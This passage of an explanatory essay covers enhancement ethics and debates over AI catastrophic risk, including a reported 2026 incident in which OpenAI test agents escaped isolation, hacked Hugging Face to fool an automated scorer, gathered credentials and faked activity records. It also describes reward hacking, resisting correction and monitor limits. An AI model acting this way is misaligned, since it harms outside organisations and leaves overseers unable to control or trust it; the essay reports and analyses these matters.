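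Bostrom and Ord discuss almost the same example, with everyone four inches taller, and agree that the extra height might bring no net benefit. But resistance to disease benefits other people too, because a neighbour who can't catch measles can't give it to you. A longer healthy life is also worth having even if everybody has one.

Intelligence is partly a positional good, meaning that some of its benefit comes from having more of it than other people. A critic whom Bostrom and Ord quote asks what status Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. They would have less, because places at famous universities are largely positional. But a cleverer population might also find a cure for cancer sooner, which would benefit patients even if everyone had access to it. Parents who pay to give a child an advantage may therefore be buying something both wasteful and useful for society,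 and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

Tannsjo (2009) doubts that being cleverer would improve your life, apart from what it would let you do. He finds no evidence that it would on any reasonable account of a good life, whether based on pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of worthwhile things. Bostrom and Ord would probably answer with their story of a tribe of Australopithecus, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have imagined music, novels or jokes, and we may be equally unable to imagine what we are missing. That is a fair reply, but it also means we have no evidence about the size of the benefit. Tannsjo's argument does not challenge the indirect benefits, which matter most to people who hope for cures.

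### Gifts, authors and equals

In his 2004 essay *The Case against Perfection*, later a book, the political philosopher Michael Sandel bases his objection to designing children on the desire for mastery behind it, not on unsafe treatments or unfair access. Good parents love the child they get, and he thinks this "openness to the unbidden" teaches people to live with what they can't control. He also fears that designing children would weaken solidarity. People who regard their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky, but people who think they or their parents earned those talents may feel they owe nothing.

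Critics can't easily accuse Sandel of status quo bias, because he thinks ambitious parents already control their children too much. Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass the reversal test.

The best reply is that choosing and accepting can go together. A couple can choose an embryo and then love everything about the child, nearly all of which they didn't choose. Sandel also supports medicine, although illness is unbidden too. He says medicine restores natural functions rather than pursuing limitless improvement. But this makes the moral line depend on what is normal, and it isn't clear why a child's poor memory should count as a gift if common and a disorder if rare.

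Sandel's point about responsibility is harder to answer. Once a test is available, refusing it is also a choice, and other people may blame you for it. He notes that many parents of children with Down's syndrome already feel judged for having them.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (English translation, 2003), he argued that someone whose genes another person has designed may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her own life. A child can argue with her upbringing and reject it as an adult, but she can't argue with a decision someone made about her genome before she was born. Habermas also thought such design would damage equality between generations, because the designed person can never have the same power over the designer. He accepted genetic treatment for serious disease because we can presume the patient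 would agree.

Nobody chooses their own genome, however, and it is not obvious why a person should feel freer because theirs arose by chance. Some genetic changes would also give a child more choices. A better memory, for example, would be useful to a lawyer, a carpenter or a monk. Habermas's objection is much stronger against parents who select genes to produce a violinist, because they are choosing a life for the child. It has little force against adults who decide to augment themselves.

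In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, some essential quality that remains when you take away race, sex, wealth and talent. He calls it Factor X. He worries that if some people changed their nature and others did not, the altered ones might claim superior rights, and the rest could no longer reply that everyone shares the same nature.

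Buchanan replies that equal moral status depends on reaching a threshold, which is the ability to reason about how to act and be held accountable for it. People above the threshold don't gain status by having more of this ability. We already apply this rule in voting, where a genius gets one vote like everyone else. The reply works well as philosophy but is less reassuring as a prediction, because people have often denied the rights of others who were plainly above the threshold. Fukuyama may therefore be right that a visible biological elite would endanger equality, even if he is wrong about what equality rests on.

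### How much is too much

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to or slightly past the best that humans can do now. He objects to radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it. He thinks our lives have value partly because of interests and relationships we share with other humans. We enjoy watching a marathon because we can imagine ourselves running it, and we would care much less about a runner who finished in ten minutes. Someone whose mind had been radically enhanced might likewise no longer care about the people and projects that had made her life worth living.

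Agar's distinction matters because many technologists, including Kurzweil, want radical enhancement. An argument that a slightly better memory would be good for you does little to support that, and Bostrom and Ord are themselves cautious about large changes.

Children are the best counterexample. A three-year-old grows into an adult with a very different mind and loses interest in nearly everything she once loved, but nobody thinks she should have stayed three. Bostrom and Ord suggest that adults might also benefit from continuing to grow. Agar can respond that we know ordinary adult life is good because billions of people have lived it, whereas nobody has lived a radically enhanced one. That is more a reason to go slowly and keep changes reversible than a reason never to start.

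### Cleverer people, bigger weapons

Savulescu has also argued against his own side. In 2008, he and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that making people more intelligent without making them morally better could help to destroy the world. They start from the claim that great harm is much easier to do than great good. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the scientific progress that gives ever smaller groups the power to kill millions, and in a population of billions, some people will want to use that power. They therefore want researchers to look urgently for moral enhancements, which are drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. Until these exist, they say, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

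Some invented numbers show why a few bad people could matter so much. If one person in 100 million would commit mass murder given the means, there are about 80 such people in a world of eight billion. If each of them gets the means and has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. A treatment that halved their number would reduce that chance to about 33%, which would be a great improvement but would still leave the world in serious danger.

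In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British philosopher John Harris disputes nearly every step of the argument. He answers the claim that harming is easier than helping with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people to Detroit in 2009. He also points out that vaccination has saved lives on as vast a scale as smallpox took them. Harris adds that catastrophes can come from incompetence as well as malice, and that cleverer people might be less incompetent.

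Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that Schuringa's opportunity was extraordinarily rare, whereas anyone with a car can drive into a crowd on any day. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the campaign that eradicated it took ten years and had to reach every country. Someone releasing the virus in major airports could cause a pandemic much faster. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, because removing one card is enough to bring it down, while keeping it up requires nearly all of them to stay in place.

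Persson and Savulescu have a stronger argument than Harris. Harris shows that people can sometimes do as much good as harm, but the danger comes from how often the opportunities arise. The worst harm also has no equally great good to offset it, because a person could end all worthwhile life on Earth for ever, which Persson and Savulescu call "Ultimate Harm", but nobody can guarantee that such life will continue for ever.

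Harris is more persuasive about delay. He reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, and says that people would meanwhile die of diseases that cleverer scientists could have cured. Andreessen makes much the same complaint about slowing AI, but Harris accepts that caution is justified if haste would kill more people than delay. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that the dangerous science might also make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend Harris's worry in a similar way.

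Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever asked for a pause in research. They say that holding back research they need would make no sense, and that some of it should go towards improving people's morals. But they suspect that technological progress became harmful overall about half a century ago, when it gave us the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and that it will remain harmful until we can handle those means responsibly.

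The two sides also disagree about why people behave badly. Harris thinks prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but point out that people often know what is right and don't do it, and more intelligence would do little to change that.

It is doubtful that moral bioenhancement would help. Persson and Savulescu admit that the techniques are not imminent and may come too late. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow notes that if a drug counts as moral enhancement because it makes people behave more kindly, then so might alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, he argues that the treatment would have to reach all of society to work as advertised, which raises the question of who would decide what counts as moral.

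Harris fears that moral enhancement would threaten freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must. Persson and Savulescu reply that a thoroughly decent person isn't less free because she could never bring herself to commit murder. They are right about her, but their reply doesn't address how she became decent. In 2008, they wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. A state that can chemically adjust its citizens' consciences would itself be a terrible danger in the wrong hands.

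Persson and Savulescu's more recent version of the argument, in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), depends less on malicious people. They agree with the philosopher William MacAskill that people rarely do harm for its own sake. But people favour themselves and those close to them, and they can do enormous damage to others by accident or as a side effect. Partiality towards one's own children is much more common than a wish to kill millions, which makes the argument more realistic but the proposed cure less realistic.

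### Good under which conditions

The philosophers keenest on augmentation give little support to the claim that it is "good without reservation". Bostrom and Ord assume a safe and affordable method, Savulescu leaves the decision to parents, and Harris would accept delay if haste led to more deaths. None of the objections shows that augmentation is wrong in itself, so the case for it holds, but only if it is safe, accessible and consensual.

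An augmentation's safety has to include the safety of people who don't use it. A pill could be harmless to everyone who swallowed it and still help one of them build a weapon. Ultimate Harm could not be a transition cost, although the medical side effects of augmentation might be.

Unequal access to augmentation is more a reason to provide it publicly than to ban it. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read until everybody could. It clearly would not have been, but the comparison works less well for abilities that are valuable mainly as an advantage over others, because people without them may lose what others gain.

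Consent to augmentation is fairly simple for an adult, unless an employer or rivals leave them little choice. An embryo can't consent, so parents have to ask whether almost any child would later be glad to have the trait. Resistance to disease easily passes that test, but a gift for the violin, chosen because the father always wanted to play, does not.

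## The case that catastrophic risk is a different kind of cost

Persson and Savulescu's Ultimate Harm would come from people with dangerous tools. Many AI researchers are more worried about the tool itself. They think a superintelligence could take control away from humanity for good, perhaps by killing everyone, even though nobody wanted it to. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers may build AI systems with goals that nobody intended.
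2. Most goals would give a system reason to resist correction and to gain resources.
3. A sufficiently capable system would succeed.
4. The first failure of this kind may leave nobody able to try again.

A transition cost has to be temporary, bounded, recoverable and compensable. Each of the four steps removes or weakens at least one of these conditions.

### From a wrong goal to a permanent loss

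Engineers write ordinary software line by line, so when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. A modern AI system instead comes from a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the system's answers and actions score well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that nobody can set these numbers by hand to give a system a particular goal, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads.

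Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn the goal of cleaning the floor or the goal of keeping dirt out of view. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the robot discovers that it can sweep dirt under a rug. AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, and developers have not managed to train it out of current models. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception.

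An unintended goal weakens the case that the loss is bounded. If nobody knows what a system is pursuing, nobody can predict how it will behave in a situation unlike its training, or how much damage it might do. An unintended goal isn't a catastrophe in itself, since a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot.

The second step rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. An AI trying to prove theorems and one trying to sell shoes will both do better if they keep running, keep their present goals and have more money and computers. This is true even if neither hates people or fears death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if someone switches it off. Instrumental convergence threatens the condition that the loss is temporary. Most faults end because somebody notices and fixes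 them, but a system with a reason to avoid correction might hide the fault, or behave well while people are testing it.

A system that has a reason to do something may still not do it, though. Its goals might be too weak or short-lived to make a long struggle worthwhile, or it might prioritize obeying people over finishing the task. The second step therefore describes a tendency, and experiments have to measure how strong it is in real systems.

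Yudkowsky and Soares support the third step with the example of playing the best chess program, where you can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict its moves. The world is messier than chess, and the limits on intelligence that Amodei lists, such as missing data and slow experiments, would also apply to a hostile AI. Still, the millions of fast copies he imagines could earn money, hire people and persuade them, so they would not need robots at first. Scher and colleagues write that the AI might then kill us to stop us building a rival, or that we might die as a side effect of what it was doing, much as animals die when we build a road. If the third step is right, the loss is no longer bounded, because nobody would be left with the power to limit it.

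Finally, engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and they can study the failures of weak AI systems in the same way. But a weak system that would lose a struggle with people has a reason not to start one, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger system would behave. The most important test is the first one on a system strong enough to win. If people fail it, they cannot recover from the loss or be compensated for it.

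### Misuse and seizures of power

In these scenarios the AI acts against everyone's wishes, including its makers'. AI could also do great harm by doing exactly what somebody asked. A terrorist might use it to design a virus (misuse), or a general or company might use it to take over a country (a seizure of power). Scher and colleagues list wars, large cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance among the dangers of AI as a tool, and think humanity could probably survive all of them.

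Recovery seems possible after most misuse. Even a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would leave others to rebuild, although nobody could compensate the dead. Recovery from a seizure of power is less clear. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler whose AI did these jobs would not face that check, and might pass the system on to successors indefinitely. The loss could be permanent even if everybody survived, so it would count as an existential risk.

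Some critics think the danger comes entirely from people. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the risk in "technofascists" who control the software. Someone can reject the misalignment argument entirely and still believe that AI could do lasting harm.

A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would solve much of the misalignment problem, but it would also be more useful to a terrorist or dictator.

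### What happened at Hugging Face

Until recently, the evidence for the first two steps came mainly from theory and small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately with no internet access. Without any person telling them to, they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

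Two staff members of METR and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

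The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some were impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got them. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was a search for clues about how to fool that scorer. They were wrong about how it worked, and the effort did not raise their scores.

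This is good evidence for the first step of the argument. The agents were instructed to use only the intended method, but they spent days looking for ways around it. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task's limits had become more common during an earlier training run, which unintentionally reinforced this form of cheating.

The incident also gives the second step some support. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. In the cases they saw, the records were meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people would have read them too. But the agents discussed their plans quite openly in their written reasoning,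 which a system seriously trying to hide from its makers would presumably have disguised first.

At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in, although many had noted in their reasoning that it was wrong and outside the task. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and another that objected to a plan to send a stranger a misleading email.

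These events give much less support to the third step. The agents surprised their makers, but people discovered what they were doing, stopped them and repaired the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI has since changed how it isolates and monitors its agents, much as an airline would change its procedures after a crash. But people can learn from a small failure only if they notice it. OpenAI staff had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

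The agents apparently meant no harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the agents had no ambitions beyond a test. But the argument for catastrophe relies on systems doing harmful things, even without malice, because those things are useful for some other purpose, and these agents did that.

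The circumstances were also unusual. An especially persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and the company had not switched on the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI says that the tendency to break into systems can fall more than a hundredfold under its normal ChatGPT set-up, and that its monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Nobody independent has confirmed those figures. The outside investigators also agreed to leave out the question of whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the question that bears most directly on extinction.

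At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet. Because both companies had incidents, it is hard to dismiss misaligned behaviour as a fluke of one company's test, but none of these incidents came close to threatening humanity.

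### What the optimists reply

Andreessen's main reply is that the argument is a "category error". He argues that living things fight to survive because evolution made them that way, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He thinks the idea that it will develop a mind of its own and decide to kill us is superstition. LeCun similarly says that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.

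Both are right that a machine needn't have a survival instinct, but the argument doesn't require an AI to be alive or conscious, or to want anything the way a person does. A chess program has no feelings about your queen, but takes it when that helps win the game. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were code that people had built and owned, but people did not control them for several days.

A better version of the objection is that a system can pursue a task without having a lasting goal for the world. Amodei, though worried about AI, takes this side in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, because it assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says real models are more complicated and have picked up many humanlike traits from their training text. The refusals and arguments on the message board fit his description fairly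 well. He doesn't find this complexity very reassuring, since a complicated model can also go wrong in ways nobody predicted.

Andreessen's second reply is that the claim of doom is unscientific. He asks what would falsify it and how we would know we were entering a danger zone. He says believers mostly answer that nobody can prove doom won't happen, and he compares them to an apocalyptic cult.

Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test the steps that lead there. They can measure how often models cheat, whether they try to avoid being switched off, and how these tendencies change as models improve. If models became much more capable while cheating less, even with no sign that they were being watched, that would be evidence against the first step.

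He does have a point about how some people argue. If they treat bad behaviour as proof that an AI is dangerous and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, no result could count in its favour. People who believe the argument should say in advance what would change their minds. Optimists should do the same, because their claim that people will keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves is just as hard to test beforehand.

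The third reply is that defences improve too. AI can help criminals attack computers, but it also helps companies find and fix the weaknesses first. It can help design vaccines as well as viruses. Accelerationists expect rival AIs to keep one another in check in much the same way. OpenAI's figures on its safeguards support this reply because they suggest that precautions the company already had would have prevented most of the trouble.

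This is a stronger answer to misuse than to misalignment. Most people want to stop terrorists and can put far more AI to work than terrorists can, although an attacker needs to find only one unprotected weak point. With misalignment, the defending AI may have the same faults as the one it is guarding against. Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that the agents had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

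### "Nobody should build it" and "build it safely"

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, which leaves open that people might build it safely one day. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed the milder Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports the project. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is small could sign it, since developers would only have to show that the chance is small before going ahead.

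Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that could postpone superintelligence for decades. They argue that societies take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give. They admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, cost industry a great deal and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think the halt has to cover every country because, if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

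Amodei wants companies to build powerful AI once they have made it safe. In his January 2026 essay he calls the present humanity's "technological adolescence", a dangerous stage he thinks we can't avoid but can get through. He criticises people who called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, because he thinks they provoked a backlash and made the subject partisan. He prefers limited rules for now, since regulations often backfire and the sceptics may be right. He says much stronger action might be necessary later, but only with better evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

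The two conclusions differ mainly over whether that evidence will arrive in time. Amodei's approach works if AI systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive failure could come without a useful warning. The attack on Hugging Face supports Amodei's case, because it was a serious failure that people survived and learned from. It is also the sort of evidence he asked for, and his demands have grown. By 30 November, he was calling for the American government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

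Others in the industry were moving in the same direction. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to it. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling either unlimited recursive self-improvement or an AI a thousand times more capable than them in every field. He also criticized the industry's "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve.

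Wang was vague about what to do instead. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, made the same complaint more sharply in Common Dreams. He said the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China, which would take power away from people like Wang. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a second post, in which Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed a model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted companies to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than self-improving AI.

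Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Their favourite comparison was the self-driving car. Once it is clearly safer than a human driver, they argued, people who insist on driving themselves endanger others for no good reason. Amodei had said something similar about "life-critical" decisions. Altman, by contrast, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

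Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), he was happy for AI to drive cars, design cancer drugs and write whole programs by itself, but not to decide how people are governed.

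That is a reasonable line to draw, but it may be hard to maintain. Handing over a task is safe as long as you can take it back. If self-driving cars turned out to be dangerous, people could go back to driving, at least while enough of them still knew how. If an AI ran the army, taking the army back would require the AI's cooperation. Some tasks fall on both sides of the line. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that by September, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. Writing software is an ordinary job, but this code includes the software used to make the next Claude.

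On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman extended the worry to perfectly aligned AI. They wrote that even then, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. Most of the case for catastrophe depends on an AI having a goal that nobody intended, but this worry doesn't. An AI could follow every instruction faithfully while people lost the ability to judge what they were asking for. The warning is striking because Altman had expected a gentle singularity eighteen months earlier.

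LeCun was unmoved by the exchange. He pointed out that AI still fails at many routine things a child can do, and concluded that it is a long way from general intelligence.

### How likely experts think it is

Researchers have been asking AI experts about catastrophe for more than a decade, and the answers vary widely. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst outcome.

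The groups behind that average differed widely. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the worst outcome a 24% chance, while those from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave it 8%. The conference group also gave the best outcome a higher chance, 28% against 20%. So the people who spent their time thinking about general AI expected it to matter more, whether the outcome was good or bad.

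A much larger survey in 2023, by Katja Grace and colleagues, drew replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Scher and colleagues cite its finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

In the same survey, the wording of the question affected the answers. One group was asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and its median answer was 5%. Another group, asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median answer of 10%. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster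 easier to imagine.

Skilled forecasters tend to give lower estimates than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated the question for months but hardly changed their estimates. Superforecasters earn their records on questions that are resolved within a year or two, so it is hard to know how well their skill applies to this one.

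Well-known individuals often give higher figures, but not always for the same event. Hinton's 10 to 20% is for AI wiping out humanity. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, put the chance of an outcome that "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. Amodei has given 10 to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could fall well short of extinction.

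Part of the spread arises because the argument multiplies four probabilities. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 41%. At 50% per step the result is about 6%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%. Moderate differences over each step therefore become huge differences over the conclusion, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check the estimates against. Experts gave all of these survey answers before July 2026. Anyone who gave the first step a low probability because they doubted that AI systems would pursue aims their makers never gave them has good reason to raise it now.

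## The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor refuse to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. They think we have neither records of similar events, like the accident records an insurer uses to price a policy, nor a precise model, like the one a poker player uses to work out the odds from the deck. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they reason instead from how powerful technologies have usually spread.

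"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. It argues that AI is a tool people can keep control of, that its effects will take decades, and that nobody needs drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs to manage it. It rejects both Andreessen's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears, because both treat AI as a force that will remake society by itself.

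### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages, and rapid invention does not make the later stages equally fast. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor that writes software. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of running a company.

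Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a simulated game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone. Test results can also overstate how well a tool will work in practice. The software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe them.

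The number of people who use AI can also make adoption look deeper than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Forty years of the dynamo

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But the economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. David (1990) estimated that both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

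A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned the belts driving every machine at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around it. When they first switched to electricity, many put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and gained very little. The large gains came in the 1920s with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. As Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, owners could then use single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required.

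Owners had good reason to wait. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it didn't pay to replace a steam factory that still worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new electric factory costs $100,000 and saves $4,000 a year. At 6%, interest on the cost is $6,000 a year, which is more than the saving, so an owner with a working steam plant should keep it. Once the plant wears out, he has to build a new factory anyway. If a steam factory would cost $90,000, the electric one costs only $10,000 more, which adds $600 a year in interest and still saves $4,000. He therefore switches when the old plant wears out, perhaps twenty years after the technology was ready.

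A firm can start using AI in an afternoon without altering its buildings, but it may have to change how it divides up work, checks it and decides who is responsible. If a law firm's lawyers use a program that drafts contracts in minutes, but a partner still has to read every line, clients may not get their contracts much sooner.

### Why intelligence might not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the argument that a sufficiently capable AI could overpower us and cause a catastrophe. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people get it mainly from knowledge and tools. For example, our brains have hardly changed since prehistoric times, but we can now alter the planet's climate. Since AI is one of those tools, they compare an advanced AI with people who are also using AI, and doubt that the AI would be much more capable.

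In chess, calculating speed matters so much that a human partner adds almost nothing to a good program. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that few important tasks are like that, and it makes two predictions that could prove it wrong if they fail. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction would not be refuted by an AI that raised more money for charity than a professional fundraiser, because people often give willingly.

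Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Many safety researchers concentrate instead on making powerful systems trustworthy. Engineers already know some ways to keep a system's power in check, such as giving it access only to what it needs, monitoring it for odd behaviour, and building circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. A person could also approve every action, but that would be slow, and the person would soon start approving actions without checking them.

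Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they did it. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, whereas many factory workers now program robots and monitor assembly lines. They think the market will push firms to supervise AI because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. This is a plausible forecast of what people will do, but it leaves open how many people employers will need, since one supervisor might watch a hundred agents.

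### Resilience instead of restriction

A request for a persuasive email can look the same to an AI model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and well-trained staff can still stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would strengthen defences, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers and fund research into how criminals actually use AI.

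"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. It argues that such rules become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that they would leave many products dependent on a few models. One flaw could then affect all of those products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

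They concede that making models widely available could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever arrived. They advise releasing models cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the decision to release one would be difficult to reverse.

### An ordinary transition still needs laws

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of AI's harms could meet the four conditions for a transition cost. Slow diffusion would give people time to notice failures while they were small, which would help keep the losses bounded and recoverable. But the harms might still last for decades, and slow diffusion would not guarantee that the people who lose out are compensated.

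The two authors expect AI to increase inequality, weaken the press, make surveillance easier and eliminate many jobs in particular occupations. They point out that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and that socialism arose partly in response. They want governments to strengthen safety nets, compensate people who lose from automation, and consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

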